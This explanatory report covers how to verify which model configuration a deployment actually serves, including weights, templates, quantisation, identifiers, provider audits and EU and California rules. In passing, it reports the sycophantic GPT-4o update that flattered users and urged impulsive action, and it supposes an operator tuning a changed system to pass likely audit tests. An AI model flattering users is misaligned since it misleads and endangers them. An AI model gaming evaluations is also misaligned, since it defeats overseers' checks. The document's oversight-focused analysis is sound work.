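# Verifying the Runtime Configuration of Deployed Language Models

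## The parts of a running language model

A large language model is a program that continues text, one fragment at a time. People usually know it as a service with a single name, but its answers come from several parts: a file of numbers produced by training, the software that loads and runs the file, instructions from the company that operates the service, and settings that control how the software picks each fragment. Everything in this system except the user's input is the deployment's configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) counts as configuration any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. Its list includes weights, system prompts, tools, safety filters, serving code, hardware and the routing that sends each request to a particular machine.

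Verifying a runtime configuration means establishing which versions of these parts are in use while the service answers people. Verification is needed because people rely on a deployment for months after someone else evaluates and approves it, and its operator may update any part of it in that time without changing the name.

In a hypothetical deployment, a hospital wants patients to book appointments by chat. A software supplier builds the assistant on an open-weight model, whose publisher lets anyone download the weights. The model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. To save memory, the supplier runs it with 4 bits per parameter instead of the 16 in the publisher's file. The supplier adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on booking conversations, and a system prompt that tells the model to handle appointments and leave medical questions to staff. It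 also gives the assistant one tool to look up free slots and another to book them. The hospital tests and approves this setup, and the supplier continues to run the server.

### One request from start to finish

When a patient writes "Can someone look at my knee next week?" on the booking page, the page sends the server that message and the conversation so far. It also sends the name of a model, the system prompt, the tool manifest (the list of tools with their names, descriptions and input formats) and perhaps some sampling settings.

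The server first uses a rule called the chat template to turn this bundle into one piece of text, because a chat model, like any other language model, only continues a sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the template joins the messages and adds special markers to show where each speaker begins and ends. Different models need different markers, even when they descend from the same base model, and the wrong ones make answers drastically worse. Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows that the developer also passes tools to the template, as structured descriptions. For many models, the template adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the patient's message instead of answering. The finished text is the resolved prompt, most of which the patient did not type.

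A tokenizer then splits the resolved prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer has to match the weights, so publishers typically version and distribute the two together (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

The numbers go to the loading runtime, also called an inference engine. This software copies the checkpoint, the stored file of weights, into a graphics processor's memory at startup, then runs the tokens through those weights. Modular's *How does LLM inference work* explains that the runtime converts each token into a vector, sends the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Lower precision changes the scores because it rounds the weights. The choice of runtime can also change them. Cesarano and Monperrus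 note that inference engines translate the model's operations into hardware-specific routines, whose details can alter the numerical results even when the checkpoint stays the same.

Raw scores become probabilities through a formula with one adjustable setting, the temperature *t*. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) gives it in the standard form. If s(v) is the raw score of token v, then

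p(v) = exp(s(v)/t) / Σ exp(s(w)/t)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Suppose the model is partway through a request to the look-up tool and must fill in a day. "Tuesday" has a score of 3, "Wednesday" 2 and "Friday" 0, and everything else is negligible. At temperature 1 the probabilities come to about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At temperature 0.5 they are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. The weights are identical in both cases, yet Wednesday is more than twice as likely at the higher setting.

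The runtime draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it meets a stopping rule. At temperature 1, two patients with identical requests would get different days about 43% of the time, so a different answer alone is not evidence that the system has changed.

When the model has produced a complete tool request, other software translates it into a call to the hospital's calendar and puts the result into the text. The model continues from there and writes the reply. Before the reply goes out, a filter may block it, rewrite it or trigger another attempt. The patient reads the output of the last step, which can differ a good deal from what the model generated.

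### Who can change what, and when

Several organisations control parts of this chain. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, divide control among model providers, application developers and end users, and observe that each party generally sees only the components it manages. Even when a model's weights are open, the software around it can remain hidden. In the hospital's case, the publisher knows the checkpoint but cannot see the server, the supplier sees nearly everything, and the hospital sees only the replies.

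The parts also differ in when they can change. The table gives the usual arrangement.

| Part | In the hospital's assistant | Who usually controls it | When it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 8-billion-parameter open-weight model | The publisher makes it, the supplier picks the version | At startup, and during service where the runtime allows live updates |
| Tokenizer | The publisher's | The publisher, unless the supplier substitutes another | At startup |
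| Loading runtime and hardware | The supplier's server | The supplier | At startup |
| Precision | 4 bits | The supplier | At startup |
| Adapter | One, for booking conversations | The supplier | At startup, during service, or by choice in each request |
| Chat template | The publisher's | The publisher, unless the supplier replaces it | At startup, or in each request if the server accepts one |
| System prompt | Appointments only | The supplier | In each request |
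| Tool manifest | Look up a slot, book a slot | The supplier | In each request |
| Sampling settings | The publisher's defaults | The publisher, the supplier and whoever writes the request | Defaults at startup, actual values in each request |
| Filters | None at approval | The supplier | Whenever the supplier edits the rules |
| Routing | One server | The supplier | During service |

The startup settings may not identify exactly which weights are loaded. In vLLM, an open-source loading runtime, the operator can specify a checkpoint's version by a commit identifier, which points to one fixed state of the files, or by a branch name, which points to newer files when the publisher updates the branch. If the operator specifies neither, vLLM uses the default version. A restart can therefore load new weights even if nobody has edited the launch command. The model name that the server reports to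 users is a separate setting, which the operator can set to any text.

A sampling setting can come from the request, the model creator's settings file or the runtime's default. Modular's rules for its own runtime give them priority in that order. vLLM also applies the model creator's file by default if there is one, according to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*. If the booking page sends no temperature, the temperature therefore depends on the model creator's file, which the hospital and the supplier may never have opened.

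An operator can replace the checkpoint while the server is running. SGLang, another open-source runtime, can load new weights from disk without a restart, provided that the new model has the same architecture and size. vLLM has a similar feature, built for reinforcement learning, in which a training process keeps sending improved weights to the server that generates text. According to vLLM's *Weight Transfer*, the server keeps a version label for its weights. An update can leave the old label in place, because recording a new one is optional, and a separate command changes the label without changing the weights.

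vLLM offers the web version of these commands only in developer mode, and SGLang refuses its administrative commands unless the operator has set up an administrator's key. These restrictions keep strangers out, but they don't stop the supplier, which holds the key to the server the hospital wants to check.

### Digests

One can compare two versions of a part by their digests instead of bit by bit. A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from any piece of data. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), published by the US standards agency NIST, specifies several such functions. One of them, SHA-256, accepts any input shorter than 2^64 bits and returns 256 bits. The hospital's checkpoint has 8 billion numbers at 16 bits each, for a total of 128 billion bits or about 16 gigabytes. That is well under the limit, and the checkpoint's digest is 64 hexadecimal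 characters long.

NIST calls these functions secure because nobody can feasibly find data that match a given digest, or find two different pieces of data that share one. Any change to the input will, with very high probability, change the digest. If the hospital recorded the digest of the checkpoint it tested and computes the same 256-bit digest from a file today, it can treat the two files as byte-for-byte identical.

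Matching hashes do not show whether the server is using this file or how the file was made. Cesarano and Monperrus write that a checkpoint's hash "authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process that produced it".

A digest may also fail to reveal a change in precision, depending on how the operator lowers it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* runs the same checkpoint at three precisions and changes only the numerical representation at the time of use, so a digest of the original file would be the same for all three. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) instead records names and SHA-256 values for the quantised files themselves. It counts every combination of checkpoint, quantisation (the number format with fewer bits) and sampling method as a distinct system, so the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of one 9-billion-parameter model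 are two systems even though they come from the same source checkpoint. The hospital would need to know whether its digest describes the original file or a quantised one.

A different digest does not necessarily mean that the model will behave differently. One extra space in the system prompt changes the digest but quite possibly none of the answers. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, remove some of this noise by writing each component's description in a standard layout before hashing it, so that formatting alone does not count as a change.

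A manifest is a list of components with a digest for each, and its coverage is the set of components it lists. Su and colleagues use six entries: the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieval system that fetches documents, the runtime's software dependencies, and the software that processes the output. The list doesn't include the sampling temperature or the chat template, so either could change while every digest still matched.

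### Declared, measured and effective configuration

"What is running" can mean three things. The declared configuration is what the operator says is running. The measured configuration is what a check reads from the system at a given moment. The effective configuration is what produced a given response. In a well-run service, all three usually agree.

LoRA is the most common kind of adapter. In vLLM, an operator names each adapter at startup, and users select one by putting its name in the request where the model's name would go. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the operator can also load and remove adapters while the server runs, or replace an adapter with new weights under the same name.

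Suppose the hospital approved version 1 of an adapter named "booking", and the supplier's records still list version 1. Some weeks later the supplier retrains the adapter and replaces version 1 with version 2. At noon one day, an auditor with access to the server computes the digest of the adapter in use, and it matches version 2. At 12:05 the supplier loads version 3, and at 12:10 a patient asks about a knee. The declared configuration then contains version 1, the measured configuration version 2 and the effective configuration version 3. Every request throughout this period uses the name "booking" and gets a plausible reply.

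This sequence requires a setting that vLLM leaves to the operator, with a warning not to use the feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. A careful supplier would leave it off, but the three can diverge even then. The base model remains available under its own name alongside the adapter, so a booking page that sends the wrong name gets answers from the base model alone. An auditor who inspected the server at that moment would find the approved adapter in memory, with every bit correct, even though it was not used to produce the reply.

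Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance as the ordinary cause of such drift. They separately consider an operator who hides a change by tuning the new system to pass the tests a checker is likely to run. They argue that in both cases a safety claim contains two assertions: that some configuration passed the evaluation, and that later users reach that same configuration. The hospital's tests support the first. For the second, the hospital has the supplier's change log, which lists only the changes somebody entered, so it may not show whether the same system still answers patients a month after the evaluation.

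## What a model's name tells you about what is running

The hospital's test report identifies the assistant by a name, and the booking page sends a name with every request. Ristea and Mavroudis define the conditions under which such a name refers to the same system during testing and when the booking page sends a request.

### When an identifier is stable

They define a function r, called a resolution, that takes an identifier i, such as a model name, and returns a configuration r(i). It can also return ⊥, meaning that the identifier has no corresponding configuration, for example because the provider has retired the model. The result may depend on who is asking and when, so the fuller form is r(i; c), where c is one occasion of use. A context C is a set of occasions, such as every request from German users in March. The identifier is stable over C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for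 every c in C. It is unstable over C if two occasions in C give materially different configurations.

A model's name can be stable over a morning but not over a year, or within one country but not across two. A safety claim is "bound" over a context if its identifier is stable there and refers to an actual configuration; otherwise it is "unbound".

An unbound claim may still be true of the system somebody tested. Suppose a second hospital repeats the first hospital's tests in the autumn and finds the assistant giving medical advice. The first hospital may have made a mistake, the second may have run the tests differently, or the supplier may have changed the system in between. A stable identifier would rule out a change of system. Without one, the hospitals can't tell which explanation is right, however carefully they worked.

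How far you can trust a model's identifier depends on what keeps it tied to one model. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to newer models at will. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Aliases are meant to give customers improvements without requiring them to edit their code. But the name deepseek-chat does not tie a test result to a particular model over any period that includes a new release.

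A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, comes with the provider's promise not to change the model. Ristea and Mavroudis compare several such naming conventions with tags in the Git version control system, which by custom mark a fixed release but which anyone with the right permissions can move. They also point out that a dated name fixes only the label. The provider can still change the filters, the serving software or the hardware behind it, and a customer has no way to check.

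A content hash is a digest used as a name. It refers to the same data in every context, but it covers only the data that was hashed. If a server returns a hash with its answer, the hash identifies the data the operator is referring to, but the user still has to trust the operator's claim that the server used that data.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's chat service, ChatGPT, had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Thursday 24 April the company began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newly trained one, and it finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the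 earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

In less than a week, the name GPT-4o referred to at least three configurations: the old version, the new version, and the new version with a revised system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, different users were running different configurations under the same name at the same time. This had also happened before the launch, when OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users.

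OpenAI routinely changed the model behind a fixed name. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later conceded that its release notes had included too little information and promised to announce even subtle updates. The name could also refer to more than one model at a time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, describes the model in ChatGPT as a custom GPT-4o, so results for the GPT-4o available through OpenAI's programming interface (API) did not necessarily apply to ChatGPT.

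The episode also shows that repeating the usual tests may reveal little. Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version generally looked good, as did its trial with users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. A customer who reran a fixed set of approval tests that weekend might have found nothing wrong either.

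*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues from theory and experiments that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably establish whether it will remain safe after an update. A good result for the old GPT-4o therefore did not assure a good result for the new one, even though OpenAI had built the new model from the old.

### OpenAI's backend fingerprint

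Responses from OpenAI's older programming interface include a short code called system_fingerprint, intended to be more precise than a model name. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) presented it as a way to track changes to the company's systems. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, recommends it for the same purpose in its documentation. If the code tracked those changes reliably, a customer could store it with a test result and check whether later responses had the same code.

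Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests, with 11,600 requests per name and 69,600 overall. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed (the number that starts the random draw), and used one account and one network address throughout, so any variation in the code had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Name in the request | Kind of name | Share of the commonest code | Distinct codes |
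|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

Dated snapshots did somewhat better than aliases, but none came close to having a single code. If pᵢ is the share of a name's requests that had code i, two requests for that name picked at random from the survey have the same code with probability Σ pᵢ², which cannot be larger than the biggest share. A developer who compared two such requests would therefore see different codes at least 92.8% of the time for gpt-4.1, and at least 81.2% of the time even for the steadiest snapshot, which is too often for a different code to be a useful alarm.

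OpenAI's system fingerprint can change even when the model does not. A large provider runs one model on many machines, whose hardware and software may differ. OpenAI (2023) defined the fingerprint as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options, so servers with different configurations would return different fingerprints even if they ran the same weights. Reports from OpenAI's developer forum fit this explanation. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer describes sending gpt-3.5-turbo four requests and getting one fingerprint three times and another once. In *System Fingerprint is different for the same seed and same model*, another developer describes fingerprints that changed between calls in a single loop. Requests going to different machines would explain these results better than the model changing between calls.

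The codes also seem to contain some information about the model. The names gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 codes, or 94% of those that appeared under the dated name. This is expected, since OpenAI documents that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no codes with any other name. If the codes described only machines, some overlap would be likely.

For gpt-4.1, the alias returned 67 codes that never appeared under the dated snapshot, while the snapshot returned only 7 that never appeared under the alias. Both names received the same number of requests, so the split should have been more even if they led to the same servers. Some requests to the alias may have gone elsewhere, but the codes are not enough to determine where.

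Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is stable enough to support an evaluation claim, but their data support only the narrower conclusion that the code cannot serve as a stable reference. They define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, yet they counted codes without comparing the answers that came with them. A matching code would also be weak evidence that two configurations are the same, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. The company now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

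### From a published evaluation to the model that answers

Abraham and Bucknall looked for any public way to connect a safety evaluation to the model that a customer reaches. They wrote 29 questions, such as whether a customer can choose an exact version, and answered them for nine companies that sell access to their own models. They added four questions for seven hosts, which run models made by others.

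One person scored all nine companies using public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to the models, and supported each score with a quotation. A co-author checked whether the quotations justified the scores but did not rescore the companies. Where all nine companies scored zero on a question, the authors searched specifically for a counterexample.

| Property | Companies out of nine |
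|---|---|
| Model names include a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documents a name that fixes an exact snapshot | 5 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets an outsider tie an API response to an evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |

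The total scores ranged from 8 points out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with a mean of 16.4. The individual counts are more informative than these totals, which combine very different things, such as a machine-readable list of changes and a notice period for retiring models. The counts in the middle of the table depend on one person's judgement. The zeros are more reliable, because one counterexample would have disproved them and the authors found none. A zero means that an outsider could not verify the property from public evidence, though the company may still keep excellent internal records.

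OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, gives results for systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not match the system names to snapshot names, so a customer cannot tell which snapshot produced the published results.

Only Anthropic named the snapshot it had evaluated. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

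Anthropic could also get credit for tying responses to evaluations if the question is read loosely. A customer can use the fixed model name in the API's response to find that model's system card, which comes close to a public link. But the provider writes that name into the response, and no public mechanism shows that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match the ones tested. Abraham and Bucknall require such proof, which no provider offers.

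A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, also from ICML 2026, came to a similar result. It checks the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts for three things: an evaluated model with a version, a version identifier that customers can see in the API, and an account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers had all three. The paper also reports four small experiments, in which behaviour varied between services that offered DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated queries. The authors could not determine what caused the differences, because no public record tied the deployed systems to a specific evaluated model. Both audits rely on public information, so they would miss anything that providers show only to large customers or regulators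 under confidentiality agreements.

The same model can also run differently on different hosts. Of the seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. It served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq offered the same weights but did not disclose its precision. Microsoft's Azure service ran GPT-5 models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own interface did not have.

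Replicate's model names were the most stable. It identified each deployment by a content hash and kept old versions available, so a tester could record the hash and request the same deployment months later. This shows that a commercial service can offer stable identifiers, though customers still have to trust Replicate to run what they request.

Customers may be unable to explain such differences. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to the same model name. About a tenth of refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it.

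Some hosts may not serve the advertised model. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) cites a study in which 45.83% of identity checks failed on unofficial services that advertised access to well-known models. Those checks infer a model's identity from its outputs, so a failure is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof.

Sometimes a name is meant to hide the model's identity. Xi describes Ox Alpha, which appeared on the model marketplace OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 with no named developer. Six days later its maker, the Chinese company Zhipu, revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. The two names were still not interchangeable, because the anonymous preview had accepted up to 1,048,576 tokens of text at a time and the official product accepted 1,310,720.

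### Contracts that discourage outside testing

A customer with no documents to rely on might test the deployed model independently, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that could prevent this. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking outright. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services for competing products, and a company could plausibly apply such a clause to a benchmark. A research group with ties to a rival developer has more reason to worry about enforcement than a hospital that checks its own booking assistant, which is an unlikely target.

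Companies enforce these clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models under its competing-products clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Hosts may also have their own rules. Together AI's terms, for example, prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

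### What the law requires when a model changes

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also provide separate information to businesses that build products on the model. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they pose. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

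How this applies to an update depends on whether the updated model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its main training run, and any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same model. The provider must keep the documentation current throughout the model's life and, if the model has systemic risk, assess its risks continuously.

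If these rules had applied in April 2025, the sycophantic GPT-4o would have counted as part of an existing model's lifecycle. OpenAI would have had to update its documentation, but Article 53 would not have required it to tell the public. The broad definition makes sense because it prevents a company from escaping its duties by retraining or renaming a model. But it also means that "the model" in EU law covers a whole line of versions, whereas a test result applies to one configuration.

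A different rule applies when another company changes the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the change used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. To reach that threshold, the hospital's supplier would have to train on about a third as much text as the publisher did, and an adapter for booking conversations needs far less.

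The publisher may be exempt as well. The documentation duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights and certain other information are public, nobody charges for it and it poses no systemic risk. The hospital's supply chain may therefore include nobody who has to keep this documentation.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to its *General FAQ*, providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

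On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 also lets the Office carry out inspections, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. These powers may let the Office see things that customers cannot.

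The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Whether the rules apply can therefore depend on whether the operator considers a change significant.

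California also relies on a judgement of this kind. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

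Ristea and Mavroudis combine two separate duties when they describe the law as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification of an AI system. The duty to justify applies to changes to a large developer's safety framework, its general plan for handling severe risks. According to the National Law Review, the developer must publish material changes to that framework, with reasons, within 30 days. A modified model requires a transparency report only if the modification is substantial, and the developer initially decides whether it is. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so under such a rule it might well have published nothing until users complained.

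Abraham and Bucknall would replace these general terms with specific triggers. A large enough change in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require new documentation. The operator would have to log any change to the system prompt, filters, tools or routing within a fixed period, whatever its apparent effect. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations. Logging every change would mean the operator no longer decides which changes are important enough to report, but the operator would still make the log entries.

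## The loading runtime and quantisation

The supplier's records for the booking assistant might list the publisher's checkpoint, its digest and a precision of 4 bits. Those entries do not determine the exact weights in the graphics processor's memory, because there are many ways to convert 16-bit weights to 4-bit ones, and the loading runtime may do the conversion itself each time it starts.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

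Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Quantisation therefore replaces each weight w with a small whole number q, and keeps a scale s that turns the whole numbers back into approximate weights. For a width of b bits, the symmetric method uses

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

q = round(w/s)

restored weight = s × q

At 4 bits the divisor is 2^3 − 1 = 7. Suppose a model has the weights 0.42, −1.27, 0.08 and 0.91. The largest absolute value is 1.27, so s is 1.27/7, or about 0.181.

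| Original weight | w/s | q | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.31 | 2 | 0.363 |
| −1.27 | −7 | −7 | −1.27 |
| 0.08 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 5.02 | 5 | 0.907 |

The third weight has become zero. Quantisation changes each weight by at most half of s, or about 0.09 here. At 8 bits, the divisor is 127 and s is 0.01, so the largest possible error falls to 0.005.

The result also depends on which weights share a scale. If the first two weights form one group and the last two another, the second group's scale is 0.91/7 = 0.13, and 0.08 becomes 0.13 instead of 0. The model in memory is then different, even though the checkpoint and bit width are the same. In practice, groups often contain 32, 64 or 128 weights. Smaller groups usually follow the original weights more closely but take more space, because each group stores extra numbers for the conversion. The 4-bit models in Kaya's *Is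 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) need 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

Rounding to the nearest value uses only the weights. Two popular alternatives, GPTQ and AWQ, also run sample text, called calibration data, through the model. According to *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026), GPTQ uses this data to choose whole numbers that reconstruct the original computation, while AWQ rescales the parts of the network that receive large inputs. Different calibration data can therefore produce different quantised weights.

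Most low-bit models also keep some layers at higher precision. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured the stored size of several models and found that a "4-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B used 5.2 bits per weight on average and a "2-bit" version 2.8. The labels made the models sound 11 to 40% more compressed than they were. (Ferrara's article for a general audience, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), has this backwards: it states that labels understate compression.)

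### Before distribution or at load time

Quantising a model before distributing it produces a new file with a new digest. A verifier who matches that digest knows exactly which whole numbers, scales and exempted layers the file contains, but not which calibration data went into them. Cesarano and Monperrus count quantised checkpoints among "trained" artefacts, whose behaviour, unlike that of a script or a prompt template, can't be inferred by inspection. The quantised file therefore needs its own tests.

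The runtime can also quantise the weights while loading them. According to vLLM's *Online Quantization*, an operator can start the server with an ordinary 16-bit checkpoint and one extra setting, and vLLM will convert most of the weights to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The conversion requires no calibration data. It also writes no second checkpoint, so the checkpoint's digest stays the same even though the converted weights in memory have half as many bits.

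vLLM also lets the operator use one scale for a whole weight matrix or one for each 128-by-128 block of weights, and leave chosen layers unconverted. These choices are in the launch settings, so a manifest that covers only the checkpoint would miss them. A digest of the weights in memory would reveal the conversion, but the auditor would need a reference digest to compare it with, and would probably have to repeat the conversion with the same software and settings to get one.

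### Activations and the key-value cache

A runtime can round a model's activations as well as its weights. Activations are the intermediate values that each layer produces as the model processes text, and the next layer multiplies them by its own weights. Engineers write W8A16 for 8-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 when both are 8-bit.

vLLM runs the same FP8 checkpoint with 8-bit activations on Nvidia's Ada and Hopper processors, but with 16-bit activations (W8A16) on the older Ampere generation. Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* attributes the difference to hardware limitations. If the supplier moved the booking assistant from one rented machine to another, the arithmetic could change without anyone editing a file or a setting.

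Quantising the key-value cache also saves memory. The runtime stores vectors called keys and values for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. According to vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache*, one launch setting reduces each number in this cache to 8 bits. The operator can use a quantisation scale of 1 throughout, have vLLM estimate the scales from random tokens at startup, or calibrate them in advance on a dataset.

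This setting once had a severe effect on long texts. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues asked a model to find a detail hidden in 128,000 tokens of text. On Hopper processors, it succeeded 91% of the time with a 16-bit cache and 13% with an 8-bit one, because the hardware lost precision when adding very long lists of numbers. A change to vLLM's attention code raised the 8-bit score to 89%, and the newer Blackwell processors never had the problem. The errors become drastic at around 100,000 tokens, so a hospital that tested only short booking conversations would probably have missed them.

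After the repair, the 8-bit cache lowered Qwen3.5-27B's scores on reasoning tests by at most 0.7 points. Kimi-K2.5, with uncalibrated scales, did slightly worse at every text length, although the error bands overlapped.

A useful record therefore needs more than a bit width. The table lists what it should contain.

| What has lower precision | Does the checkpoint's digest cover it? | What to record |
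|---|---|---|
| Weights, quantised before distribution | Yes, if it is the quantised file's digest | Source checkpoint, method, bit width, group size, calibration data, exempted layers |
| Weights, quantised at load time | No | Method, bit width, group or block size, any calibration data, exempted layers, engine version, launch flags |
| Activations | No, apart from any scales stored in the file | Bit width, how the engine sets the scales, calibration data, exempted layers, engine version, flags, processor model |
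| Key-value cache | No, apart from any scales stored in the file | Bit width, source of the scales, calibration data, exempted layers, engine version, flags, attention kernel, processor model |

The record must include the engine version even if it lists every flag, because a new version can change a default or, as with the attention code, the arithmetic behind the same flag. Kadvani and colleagues propose a similar seven-item checklist for people who publish measurements of quantised models. It includes the checkpoint's revision, the engine version, every non-default flag and the calibration data. None of the sources they surveyed reported all seven items. Abraham and Bucknall found that commercial hosts often publish even less.

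### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

At temperature zero, the runtime always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. Identical requests can still get different answers because the scores vary slightly from one run to the next.

The variation comes from rounding during addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format that can represent only numbers about 0.0078 apart just above 1. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again. With 32 bits, both orders give the same result.

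A language model's scores come from many such sums. The routines that compute them on a graphics processor, called kernels, split each sum into parts that run in parallel, and the split depends on the processor and the amount of work. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a busy server handles requests in batches to save time, so the same request can be in a small batch at one moment and a large one at the next, which changes the order of the additions.

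Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to how parallel threads are scheduled. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this. The lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one processor and got the same bits every time. It concludes that a server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same answers, and that answers vary mainly because the batch size changes. For the hospital, this means a patient's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

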